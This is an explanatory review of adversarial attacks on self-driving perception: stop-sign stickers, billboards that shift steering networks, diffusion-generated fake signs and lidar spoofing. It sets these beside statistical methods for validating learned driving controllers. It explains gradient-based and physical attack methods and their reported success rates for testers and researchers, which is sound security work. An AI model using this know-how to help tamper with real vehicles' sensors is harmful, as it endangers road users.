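# Adversarial perturbation of self-driving perception and the statistical validation of learned driving controllers

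## What a learned driving system does and what a perturbation is

A self-driving car runs software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these parameters by training the network on recorded examples rather than by writing rules. A small change to the network's input can cause a wrong output, such as a few stickers on a stop sign, a printed pattern on the road or a faint overlay on the camera image. A perturbation is any such change to what the vehicle senses. It can be digital (made in the data) or physical (made in the world), and it can be accidental or intended to make the car fail.

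Statistical validation means running a system many times under conditions like those of its intended use and estimating from the number of failures how often it will fail. Testing a learned driving controller (a neural network that outputs a steering, speed or trajectory command) requires both statistical validation and the study of perturbations, because neither replaces the other. For example, a car that fails under one in ten million random disturbances may still fail every time someone deliberately chooses the disturbance.

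### A stop sign on its way through the system

A modular driving system has separate components, which *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists as perception, localisation, planning and control. When a car with such a system approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its camera sends a frame to an object detector, a perception network that returns a box around the sign with a label and a confidence score.

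A single box does not stop the car, because a tracker links boxes from frame to frame and opens a track only after several detections in a row. It deletes the track only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, as four detections and six misses. The planner uses the tracked sign to compute a speed profile that ends at the stop line. The controller converts the profile into braking, so the car is moving slightly more slowly when it captures the next frame. Testers call this arrangement a closed loop because the controller's actions change what it senses next.

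What an attack must achieve depends on timing. The car that Wang and colleagues simulated needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph. At 20 frames a second, it collects roughly 45 frames between 45 m and 15 m from the sign. A hiding attack, which makes the system miss an object that is there, must leave no live track when the car reaches the 15 m mark. An appearing attack, which makes the system report an object that is not there, must last long enough to open a track. Some commercial sign readers make hiding harder. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that they commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack on these readers therefore has to work at every moment when a detection could trigger that memory.

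An end-to-end system uses one network to map the frame to a command, with no boxes, tracks or separate planner. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) uses a small NVIDIA network of this type. It takes a colour image of 160 by 320 pixels, passes it through five convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and four fully connected ones, and outputs a single number, with −1 for left and 1 for right. That network only steers, so a stop sign has no bearing on its output. To stop for a sign, a network must also command speed or a trajectory. Newer planners do this, including DriveVLM and CarLLaVA, which combine camera images with a language model and are described in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025). Small steering networks remain useful for testing attacks, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks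 on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) attacks one on real vehicle hardware.

In a modular car, a tester can check whether the detector missed a sign, the tracker dropped it or the planner failed to act on it. An end-to-end car gives the tester only the command to inspect, and error in that command is a matter of degree. Wu and colleagues note that changing the steering output from 1.00 to 0.99 would hardly count as a successful attack.

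### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Research on adversarial perturbation took its present form in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a label they had chosen. They found such a change for every sample on every network they studied, usually one too faint to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness to the networks being nearly linear, and used this to derive a one-step method for computing perturbations from the network's gradient. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early evasion attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently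 finding the optimisation approach in 2013. Theoretical work continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the same definition.

An adversarial example is an input with a perturbation chosen to make a network give a wrong output. The perturbation budget is a numerical limit on how large that perturbation may be. One common budget lets no colour value change by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an image classifier with ε = 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Another budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which Szegedy and colleagues minimised. A patch budget limits the area instead, so the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one region. Wang and colleagues confined their patches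 to the face of the sign.

These budgets do not convert simply into one another. The 160-by-320 frame holds 153,600 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.5, which also allows an attack to switch only two values from 0 to 1. Papers sometimes confuse Euclidean and per-pixel limits. Wu and colleagues state their limit as a Euclidean length of 0.03 (8/255), but their main attack adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every pixel, which is a per-pixel limit. On a frame of this size, a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length about 400 times the stated limit.

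The attacker's knowledge of the network matters as much as the changes the attacker may make. A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters. A black-box attacker can observe only its outputs, or nothing at all, and NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. Because companies keep their driving networks confidential, *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, assumes an attacker who works on an open-source network with the same function and hopes the result also works on the target. Transfer is the success of a perturbation computed on one network, the surrogate, against another. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on handwritten digits with six small classifiers. Perturbations that always fooled the network they were computed on caused errors on the others at rates from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair. A black-box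 test that finds nothing may therefore show only that the tester picked a poor surrogate. NIST's main reason for analysing white-box attacks is that they represent the worst case.

The effect of a perturbation can be measured at the level of the model or the system. A model-level result concerns a network's output on single frames. A system-level failure, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define it, occurs when the vehicle's behaviour violates its functional or safety requirements. They narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers on attacks at this level. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that a weakness in perception seldom stays isolated, because planning and control use its output with little human oversight. However, Wang and colleagues found that perception errors do not always cause system-level failures. The most effective attack they reproduced, against the YOLOv2 detector, hid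 the stop sign in an average of 71.2 per cent of frames, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

Part of the explanation is that the average covers nine distance bands out to 45 m, and beyond 20 m this detector did not find even the clean sign. Averaged the same way, the clean sign went undetected 66 per cent of the time. The tracker explains much of the rest. In another of their tests, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 m. If misses are independent, as they were in the simulation, the chance of six misses in a row at that rate is below one in a million.

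### Three questions that a test may answer

*Does any harmful perturbation exist within the budget?* One example is enough to show that one does, but failed searches, however many, can't show that none exists. That requires a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation in the budget. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives two variants of the question: how large the budget can grow before an adversarial example appears, and which perturbation within the budget raises the network's prediction error most.

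To estimate how probable failure is when disturbances occur by chance, the tester has to supply a probability distribution. For a single input, Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the expected share of random perturbations, drawn from a stated distribution and kept within the budget, that leave the output unchanged. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the approach to Webb and colleagues in 2018. For a whole car, each draw is a complete run, with its road, weather, speed and sensor noise. These runs are drawn from the operating distribution, and the failure probability is the chance that a run breaks a stated safety condition.

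*How often does a particular attacker succeed?* This is the success rate of one method with one level of knowledge and one budget. It is the easiest of the three to measure, but also the easiest to read too much into, because a better method may later succeed more often.

If no harmful perturbation exists within a budget, neither chance disturbances nor attackers confined to that budget can cause the failure. Surviving random disturbances does not show that no harmful perturbation exists, because a chosen perturbation can have a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by weights and adds them up. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε times n times the average weight size. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of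 similar magnitude their total grows only with the square root of n. With 153,600 inputs, the chosen shifts therefore move the sum nearly 400 times as far. A real network is not linear, but the steering network behaved similarly. At equal strength (ε = 1), Wu and colleagues recorded a mean change in steering of 0.4779 for the chosen perturbation and 0.0020 for random noise, a ratio of about 240. In the digit experiments, Gaussian noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits left 51 per cent correctly classified, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

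Zhao argues that estimating the chance of failure is more practical for systems in benign surroundings, where keeping the risk below an accepted threshold is enough, and ties worst-case robustness to security. This is reasonable for rain and sensor noise but less convincing for a road sign that anybody can tamper with. Even in benign surroundings, the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution of perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where that distribution is unknown, as it usually is on public roads.

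### What a clean record is worth

Testers of good systems often see no failures at all, so they need to know what zero failures in n runs implies. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any larger p would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, and in that sense the bound holds at 95 per cent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large.

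| Runs without failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 300 | about 1 per cent |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

Wang and colleagues ran each attack ten times at each speed. When none of the ten runs produces a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 26 per cent, so a reported "0 per cent violations" is compatible with an attack that causes a violation on one approach in four.

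The formula assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that nobody alters the system between them. Video frames are not independent. Four hundred frames of one printed sign on one sunny day share the print, the light and the camera, so they count as far fewer than 400 independent runs. The tester also has to fix n and the definition of failure beforehand. The 95 per cent bound no longer holds if the tester keeps driving until the record looks good or reclassifies a failure afterwards.

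### A claim that somebody can test

For the stop sign, a claim fit for testing might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

> An attacker who knows the detector's parameters uses a named method to compute a new patch for each approach, then prints it. The patch covers at most a fifth of the sign's face. The car approaches junctions drawn at random from a stated list, on dry roads in daylight, at 25 to 35 mph. It crosses the stop line without stopping in fewer than 1 per cent of approaches, at 95 per cent confidence.

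Three hundred independent approaches without a failure would support the claim. Each approach uses a new patch because 300 runs past one printed patch would test only that patch, not the method.

If the claim doesn't specify the attacker, it covers attack methods that nobody has tried. After their first round, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack on YOLOv2 around the car's braking distance, and violations at 25 mph rose from none in ten runs to ten in ten. The description must also specify the attacker's access. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates physical access, which lets someone alter objects near the road or interfere with exposed sensors, from privileged access to the car's software and stored data. Runs with stickers, however many, provide no evidence about attacks that use privileged access.

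A claim that sets no perturbation budget is false, because the attacker can cover the sign with a board. If the claim doesn't specify the conditions, there is no distribution to draw the approaches from, and the bound applies only to the conditions during testing, such as that week's weather. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* treats such surroundings as factors that can amplify or mask an attack. If the claim doesn't define the failure event, the car can pass or fail on the same set of runs, depending on whether the tester counts missed frames or crossed stop lines. If it doesn't set a confidence level, the tester can't determine how many approaches are enough, since the observed failure rate is zero after 300 clean runs but also after three.

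## Computing perturbations that mislead camera networks

A white-box attacker can calculate a harmful perturbation instead of guessing at one. For a linear score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a colour value and each w a fixed weight, the best choice is the one already described: shift every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

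If a frame has 153,600 colour values, the weights average 0.01 in size, and ε is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, each value contributes only about 0.00004, but together they add up to about 6.

### From one gradient step to many

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. The loss J(x, y) is the number that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct label y little confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, holds one slope for each colour value, and these slopes take the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one full step along their signs:

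x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t lowers the loss for that label instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Even so, it caused one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

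The weakness of a single step is that the slopes at the original image may no longer hold at the far end of the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the one-step method aims at speed and not at the best perturbation. The same paper describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, which takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

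xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Clip moves any colour value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. This is called a projection onto the budget. For a Euclidean budget, if the perturbation is longer than the limit, the attacker instead scales all of it down by the same factor until its length equals the limit.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, used both the one-step and the iterated attack against the YOLO object detector. A detector has no single label to attack, so they set the target to a list of near-zero values, which corresponds to detecting nothing. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, they allowed a very large budget of ε = 51 and ran 20 steps of size 10, enough to reach the edge of the budget and still change direction. The detector found the stop sign in 30 per cent of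 their clean photographs, in 8 per cent after the one-step attack and in none after the iterated attack.

### Pushing a steering command

A steering network outputs a number rather than a class label, so the attacker tries to change that number enough to make the car leave its lane. During a live drive, the attacker can't compute the training loss because nobody supplies the correct steering command. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with an objective J based on the network's output y, setting J = y to push the car right and J = −y to push it left. They then applied the one-step formula to every frame to increase J.

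They collected 32,000 images of human driving from two simulators and a small Turtlebot 3 robot, and trained a separate network for each. The measurements below are from the Udacity simulator and show the mean absolute change in the steering command across 800 attacks. The command normally ranges from −1 to 1.

| ε | Random noise | New perturbation for each frame | One perturbation for all frames |
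|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1448 | 0.0373 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | 0.1109 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.7329 | 0.1294 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 1.4895 | 0.1131 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.4469 | 0.1275 |

The weakest frame-by-frame attack moved the steering about five times as far as the strongest noise did. It ran at 20 to 30 frames a second on a laptop processor, and the simulated car left the road within seconds.

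The last column shows an attack that doesn't need a gradient for each live image. Wu and colleagues computed one fixed perturbation from a recorded drive. Their algorithm finds each recorded frame where the network does not yet steer in the direction the attacker wants. It takes gradient steps on that frame until the steering command changes sign, adds a small fraction of the resulting image change to the running perturbation, and clips the result to ε. At ε = 1, the fixed perturbation had about a quarter of the effect of the frame-by-frame attack, but it still made sharp corners hard to steer.

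Both attacks insert data between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access to the car's software could probably alter the steering command directly, so these results are better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a likely attack. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the steering more than random noise of the same size does. That is a low bar, and a tester needs a threshold based on how the steering change affects the car on the road.

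### Surviving print, distance and light

A perturbation computed for an image file can affect a car from outside only if it still works after being printed and photographed. In the same 2017 study, Lu and colleagues tested this with stop signs cropped from 100 of their photographs. They printed clean and perturbed versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they estimated was equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

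At 0.5 m the detector found 65 per cent of the clean prints and 29 per cent of those with the iterated perturbation. At 1.5 m it found 28 and 27 per cent, so the perturbation had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances, and would therefore make the right decision most of the time.

Lu and colleagues' own data contain an exception. Perturbations computed against a sign classifier had coarser patterns, and the one-step version worked better from further away. On the same YOLO detector, it cut the detection rate from 67 to 47 per cent at 0.5 m and from 30 to 7 per cent at 1.5 m. Each perturbation worked best at some distance, but nobody had yet optimised one to work at many. Lu and colleagues left open whether such a perturbation could exist.

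*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) supplied a way to search for one, called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of brightness, and optimises the average result over all of them:

maximise E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ], with t drawn from T

The budget limits the expected difference between the transformed images t(x′) and t(x). The attacker can't compute the average over all transformations exactly, so each step draws a few at random and averages the gradients computed through them. Averaging reinforces changes that help at most distances and tends to cancel those that help at only one.

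Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, developed a similar attack for road signs at about the same time and named it Robust Physical Perturbations. It minimises a sum of three terms over the perturbation δ:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

M is a mask of zeros and ones that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the background. The weight λ sets how heavily large changes are penalised. NPS, the non-printability score, takes each colour in the perturbation, multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can make, and adds up the results. A printable colour adds nothing to the score because one of its distances is zero.

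The last term is the average loss for the wrong label y* over many images xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ aligns the perturbation with the sign in each image. Among these images, Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, because synthetic transformations alone may miss physical effects.

They also used the optimiser to decide where to place stickers. A first run covers the whole sign and penalises the sum of absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation where the classifier is most vulnerable. The attacker then draws a graffiti-shaped mask over those places and runs the optimisation again.

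### The stop-sign stickers and the reply

Eykholt and colleagues tested two small classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 American signs with 91 per cent accuracy. GTSRB-CNN used German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and reached 95.7 per cent. For the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen speed-limit label and had classified the clean sign correctly under the same conditions.

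| Perturbation of the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures show that a fixed pattern can work across a wide range of views, which was the point in dispute, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails. Even if the 15 positions were a random sample, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand to match the images used in the optimisation. With a pseudo-random crop, the abstract stickers produced the intended label 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 per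 cent on GTSRB-CNN. They produced any wrong label, intended or not, 90 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN and 100 per cent on GTSRB-CNN.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), a reply from the group that had run the A4 experiment, challenged the use of cropped images. It reports that the stickered signs fooled neither YOLO nor Faster R-CNN, two standard detectors. A classifier receives an image that has already been cropped, but a detector has to find its own box and can't place it precisely, so the pattern reaches the later stages at varying scales and positions. The group saw no evidence that any pattern could withstand this variation together with changes of angle and light.

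Members of the same group supplied that evidence within two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) then extended the sticker method. It confirms that the original perturbations were not enough to fool detectors. It also describes posters and stickers that hid a stop sign, and stickers that made a detector report a stop sign where none existed. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reached a similar result against Faster R-CNN using printed signs with visible patterns. A person would probably notice the patterns but still recognise a stop sign. A moving camera therefore gives no dependable protection, though it forces the attacker to use larger and more visible changes.

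### A billboard that moves the steering

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepBillboard*, applied the same approach to steering networks. They altered a roadside billboard instead of a sign, because anyone can rent a billboard and no strict rules govern its appearance. A single printed image has to disturb the steering in every frame until the car has passed, since the next frame may otherwise correct the error.

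They first drove past a plain billboard with marked corners and used the corners to locate each billboard pixel in each frame. The optimiser then looked for the billboard image Δ that maximised

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)), f(xᵢ))

Here pᵢ projects the billboard into frame i, and L measures the distance between the disturbed command and the original one. Different frames may require conflicting changes to the same billboard pixel. To limit these conflicts, the algorithm updates only the k pixels per frame that most influence that frame's steering error. It keeps an update if the total error grows, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It also penalises unprintable colours and corrects for the way light changes colours on camera.

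They base their threshold for a dangerous error on how far the car drifts off course, which they compute as speed × time × sin(steering error). At 20 mph, an error of 19.8 degrees held for a third of a second makes the car drift one metre.

In digital tests on seven recorded scenes and four networks, the average steering error reached 41.93 degrees in the worst case. The most resistant network erred by 0.44 to 25.01 degrees, depending on the scene. Zhou and colleagues attribute its resistance to its training, which used images cropped to the road surface, and to its dropout layers, which switch off neurons at random. For the physical test, they put up a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight campus road, recorded training videos at 10 mph, printed the resulting perturbation and drove past it at 20 mph.

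| Light | Intended direction | Error predicted from training videos | Error measured | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

In Zhou and colleagues' table, the printed billboards produced only 32 to 77 per cent of the predicted error, although they describe the loss from prediction to measurement as slight in many cases. A tester who relies on digital results alone would overestimate the attack's effect by up to a factor of three.

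A person drove the car and the network processed the video afterwards, so a wrong command never moved the car and the next frame always came from a sensible position. The drift formula also treats the steering error as an error in the direction of travel. At least one of the datasets in the study records the angle of the steering wheel, which turns the road wheels by a much smaller amount. If the network also outputs the steering-wheel angle, an error of 19.8 degrees would make the car drift far less than a metre.

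### Less conspicuous signs

*ShapeShifter*'s patterns and the stop-sign stickers are easy to see, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why anyone would use them when putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes less skill. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. This is a good argument against treating hidden stop signs as a special danger. It applies less to appearing attacks, where the car brakes for a sign that the drivers around it can't see. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that changes to the sign itself are hard to hide because they must be large enough for a camera to pick up, and they stand out against the sign's plain, uniform design.

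*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method for generating pictures that could pass for a logo or street art but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. It starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model that turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a written prompt. DiffSign uses the detector's gradient to adjust the initial noise and one of the model's internal text inputs, rather than the pixels as earlier attacks did, so the result still looks like a picture instead of noise. Further terms in the optimisation focus it on the main object and keep out giveaways such as the word "STOP".

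Ma and colleagues computed the pictures to mislead the object detector YOLO v5. For stop signs they used a version trained on COCO, a general dataset of labelled photographs, and for speed limits they trained a version on TT100K, a traffic-sign dataset. They printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 m away, at several angles and in three light conditions. The detector detected the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. For the stop sign the rate was 85.4 per cent in sun, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. For a 5 km/h limit it was at least 96.6 per cent in all three conditions.

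The posters also worked on detectors not used in the optimisation. The stop-sign poster, seen head-on in sunlight, succeeded in 100 per cent of frames on Faster R-CNN, 81 per cent on YOLO v11 and 64 per cent on YOLO v4. On YOLO v4, the rate fell to 17 per cent beyond 25 m. In a digital comparison, Ma and colleagues pasted the pictures into 1,000 scenes and averaged the success rates over eight detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.7 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for an earlier text-to-image method and 17.0 per cent for SIB, an earlier pixel-level method. They also report success on two production cars.

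They asked 121 participants how the pictures looked. Only 21 per cent thought that the picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. However, most participants still found the picture odd. Only 41 per cent thought that such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, though this was well above the 12 per cent for SIB.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put the perturbation on the sign's rim, away from the number or symbol that drivers look at. Their method, TSEP-Attack, finds the sign's outline with a segmentation network and fills a thin ring along it. The ring's width is 4 per cent of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10 per cent of the pixels on average. A second network generates the pattern, with penalties for colours and textures that differ from the rest of the sign. The loss is the classifier's score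 for the true label, averaged over random rotations of up to 15 degrees and modest random changes of scale, brightness and contrast.

The test set held 265 images from 53 classes of TSRD, a traffic-sign dataset. The table shows the best digital success rate over 100 training rounds for attacks that target each classifier directly. The last column shows the success of printed patterns that Ji and colleagues computed on GTSRB-CNN.

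| Classifier | Digital success, attacked directly | Printed success, patterns from GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 51.7% |

Ji and colleagues printed only the samples that had transferred best in digital tests, so 78.3 per cent is a rate among patterns already known to work. They printed these on A4 paper, photographed them from at most 1.5 m and cropped the photographs before classification. These tests do not show that an edge patch fools a detector from a moving car, which was also the objection to the original stickers in 2017.

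### The tester's choices and the signs of a weak attack

A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak, for instance because it was computed on a poor surrogate. In Ma and colleagues' digital scenes, SIB computed on YOLO v3 succeeded in 98.6 per cent of scenes against YOLO v3 but in only 0.5 per cent against YOLO v5. A tester who owns the network should attack it directly. One who can only query it can use several surrogates or estimate the gradient from its outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes software that makes such estimates and can average gradients over a chosen number of random transformations.

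Those transformations should cover the conditions in the claim under test. A pattern optimised for rotations of up to 15 degrees may fail at 45 degrees, and that failure would reveal little about the network. More samples per step make the average more accurate but take proportionally longer, so Ji and colleagues settled on four. The budget involves a similar trade-off, because when they varied the ring's width between 2 and 6 per cent, wider rings succeeded more often but covered more of the sign.

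A gradient search can stop at a perturbation that is only locally the best, so the result depends on where the search starts. Zhou and colleagues found that starting with a yellow billboard generally led to a larger steering error than starting with a green one. A restart runs the search again from another point within the budget, usually a random one. The tester counts the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds, so the report should state the number of restarts.

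Trying more than one attack method also helps. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compares several patch attacks and measures robustness with the most effective, a four-sticker variant of Robust Physical Perturbations. The paper also notes that for perturbations spread over the whole image, AutoAttack, a ready-made set of attacks, comes within 1 per cent of newer methods on networks with some real robustness.

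Plotting success against budget exposes many weak attacks. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 4, so the best possible result can't get worse as the budget grows. Yet the effect of Wu and colleagues' fixed perturbation falls from 0.1294 at ε = 2 to 0.1131 at ε = 4. An attacker with the larger budget could have used the smaller perturbation, so the drop reflects the limits of the search, not those of the network. Wu and colleagues explain that a stronger fixed pattern raises the command on some frames and lowers it on others. Their algorithm also stops working on a frame once the command has the right sign, which leaves part of a larger budget unused. A budget of half the colour range lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, so an attack is broken if the classifier still does better than guessing at that budget.

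The other plot shows success against the number of steps. If twenty steps do no better than one, the step size or the gradient is probably wrong, unless one step already succeeds nearly every time. If the curve is still climbing when the run ends, the reported rate is too low. Zhou and colleagues' curves rose quickly, then slowed after about 400 of 1,000 iterations, while Ji and colleagues' were still rising for MobileNetV3 and ResNet50 after 100 rounds.

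The tester has to draw this plot under the conditions the claim covers. In the A4 experiment, the attack computed perturbations against the classifier in either one step or twenty. YOLO detected none of the perturbed signs in the cropped image files. When the signs were printed and tested at 1.5 m, it detected 7 per cent of the one-step signs and 20 per cent of the twenty-step signs. The extra steps may have fitted the perturbation more closely to the classifier and to an image file that no camera would reproduce.

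## Misleading lidar, depth estimation and driving models that read text

The attacks described so far change what a camera records. Many self-driving cars also carry a lidar, a sensor that fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. The light travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × return time / 2

An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 m away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. The lidar repeats this measurement at many vertical and horizontal angles. Each echo gives one point, and the points together form a point cloud. A neural network then detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians in this cloud.

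An attacker can spoof a lidar by aiming a laser at it to add false returns or suppress true ones. An attacker can also build an object whose shape produces a point cloud that the network misreads. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor spoofing, reports that both attacks commonly have a maximum range of up to 100 m, which is the firing range of the lidar.

### False and missing returns

A simple lidar can't distinguish its own echo from a similar pulse that arrives while it is receiving. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes two early experiments that exploited this. Petit and colleagues replayed the lidar's pulses from another position, and the delay made the false points appear farther away than the attacker's device. Shin and colleagues later placed points closer than the device. To do that, an attacker must predict when the lidar will fire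 and send the false pulse before the lidar's own pulse reaches the device.

False points are harmless unless the detector draws a box around them. The 2019 paper found that blindly injected points did not achieve this, but points arranged by optimisation succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) then found a weakness that several detectors shared. A real car that is far away or partly hidden returns only a few points, so detectors have to accept sparse groups of points as cars. They also accepted such groups directly in front of the vehicle with nothing in the way, where a real car would return many more points. An attack based on this weakness needed no knowledge of the networks' parameters and had an average success rate of about 80 per cent.

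Those rates are for an older generation of sensors. *WIP* (2023), a progress report on object-removal attacks, criticises earlier studies for testing a single lidar model and ignoring the protections in newer ones. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested newer lidars in a 2024 study, which the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) summarises. The most important protections are timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse leaves, so the attacker can no longer predict it. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognisable pattern, and the lidar rejects echoes that lack it.

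Timing randomisation makes it much harder to place a convincing false car, because every spoofed pulse has to arrive at the right moment. Hiding a real object takes less precision. The 2024 study introduced a removal attack that floods the receiver with rapid pulses and so needs no synchronisation with the lidar. Testers should therefore report attacks that add objects separately from attacks that hide them, since a sensor that resists false objects may still miss real ones under attack.

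Attackers also have to keep the laser aimed at a moving car, which earlier demonstrations had managed only at speeds up to 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to track the lidar on an approaching vehicle and keep the laser on it. They also adapted the removal attack to work on recent lidars with pulse fingerprinting. They report that they could spoof a lidar from up to 110 m away, and that at least 96 per cent of attempts hid an object from a car driving at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m from the object. To stop within that distance, the car would have to brake immediately at about 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

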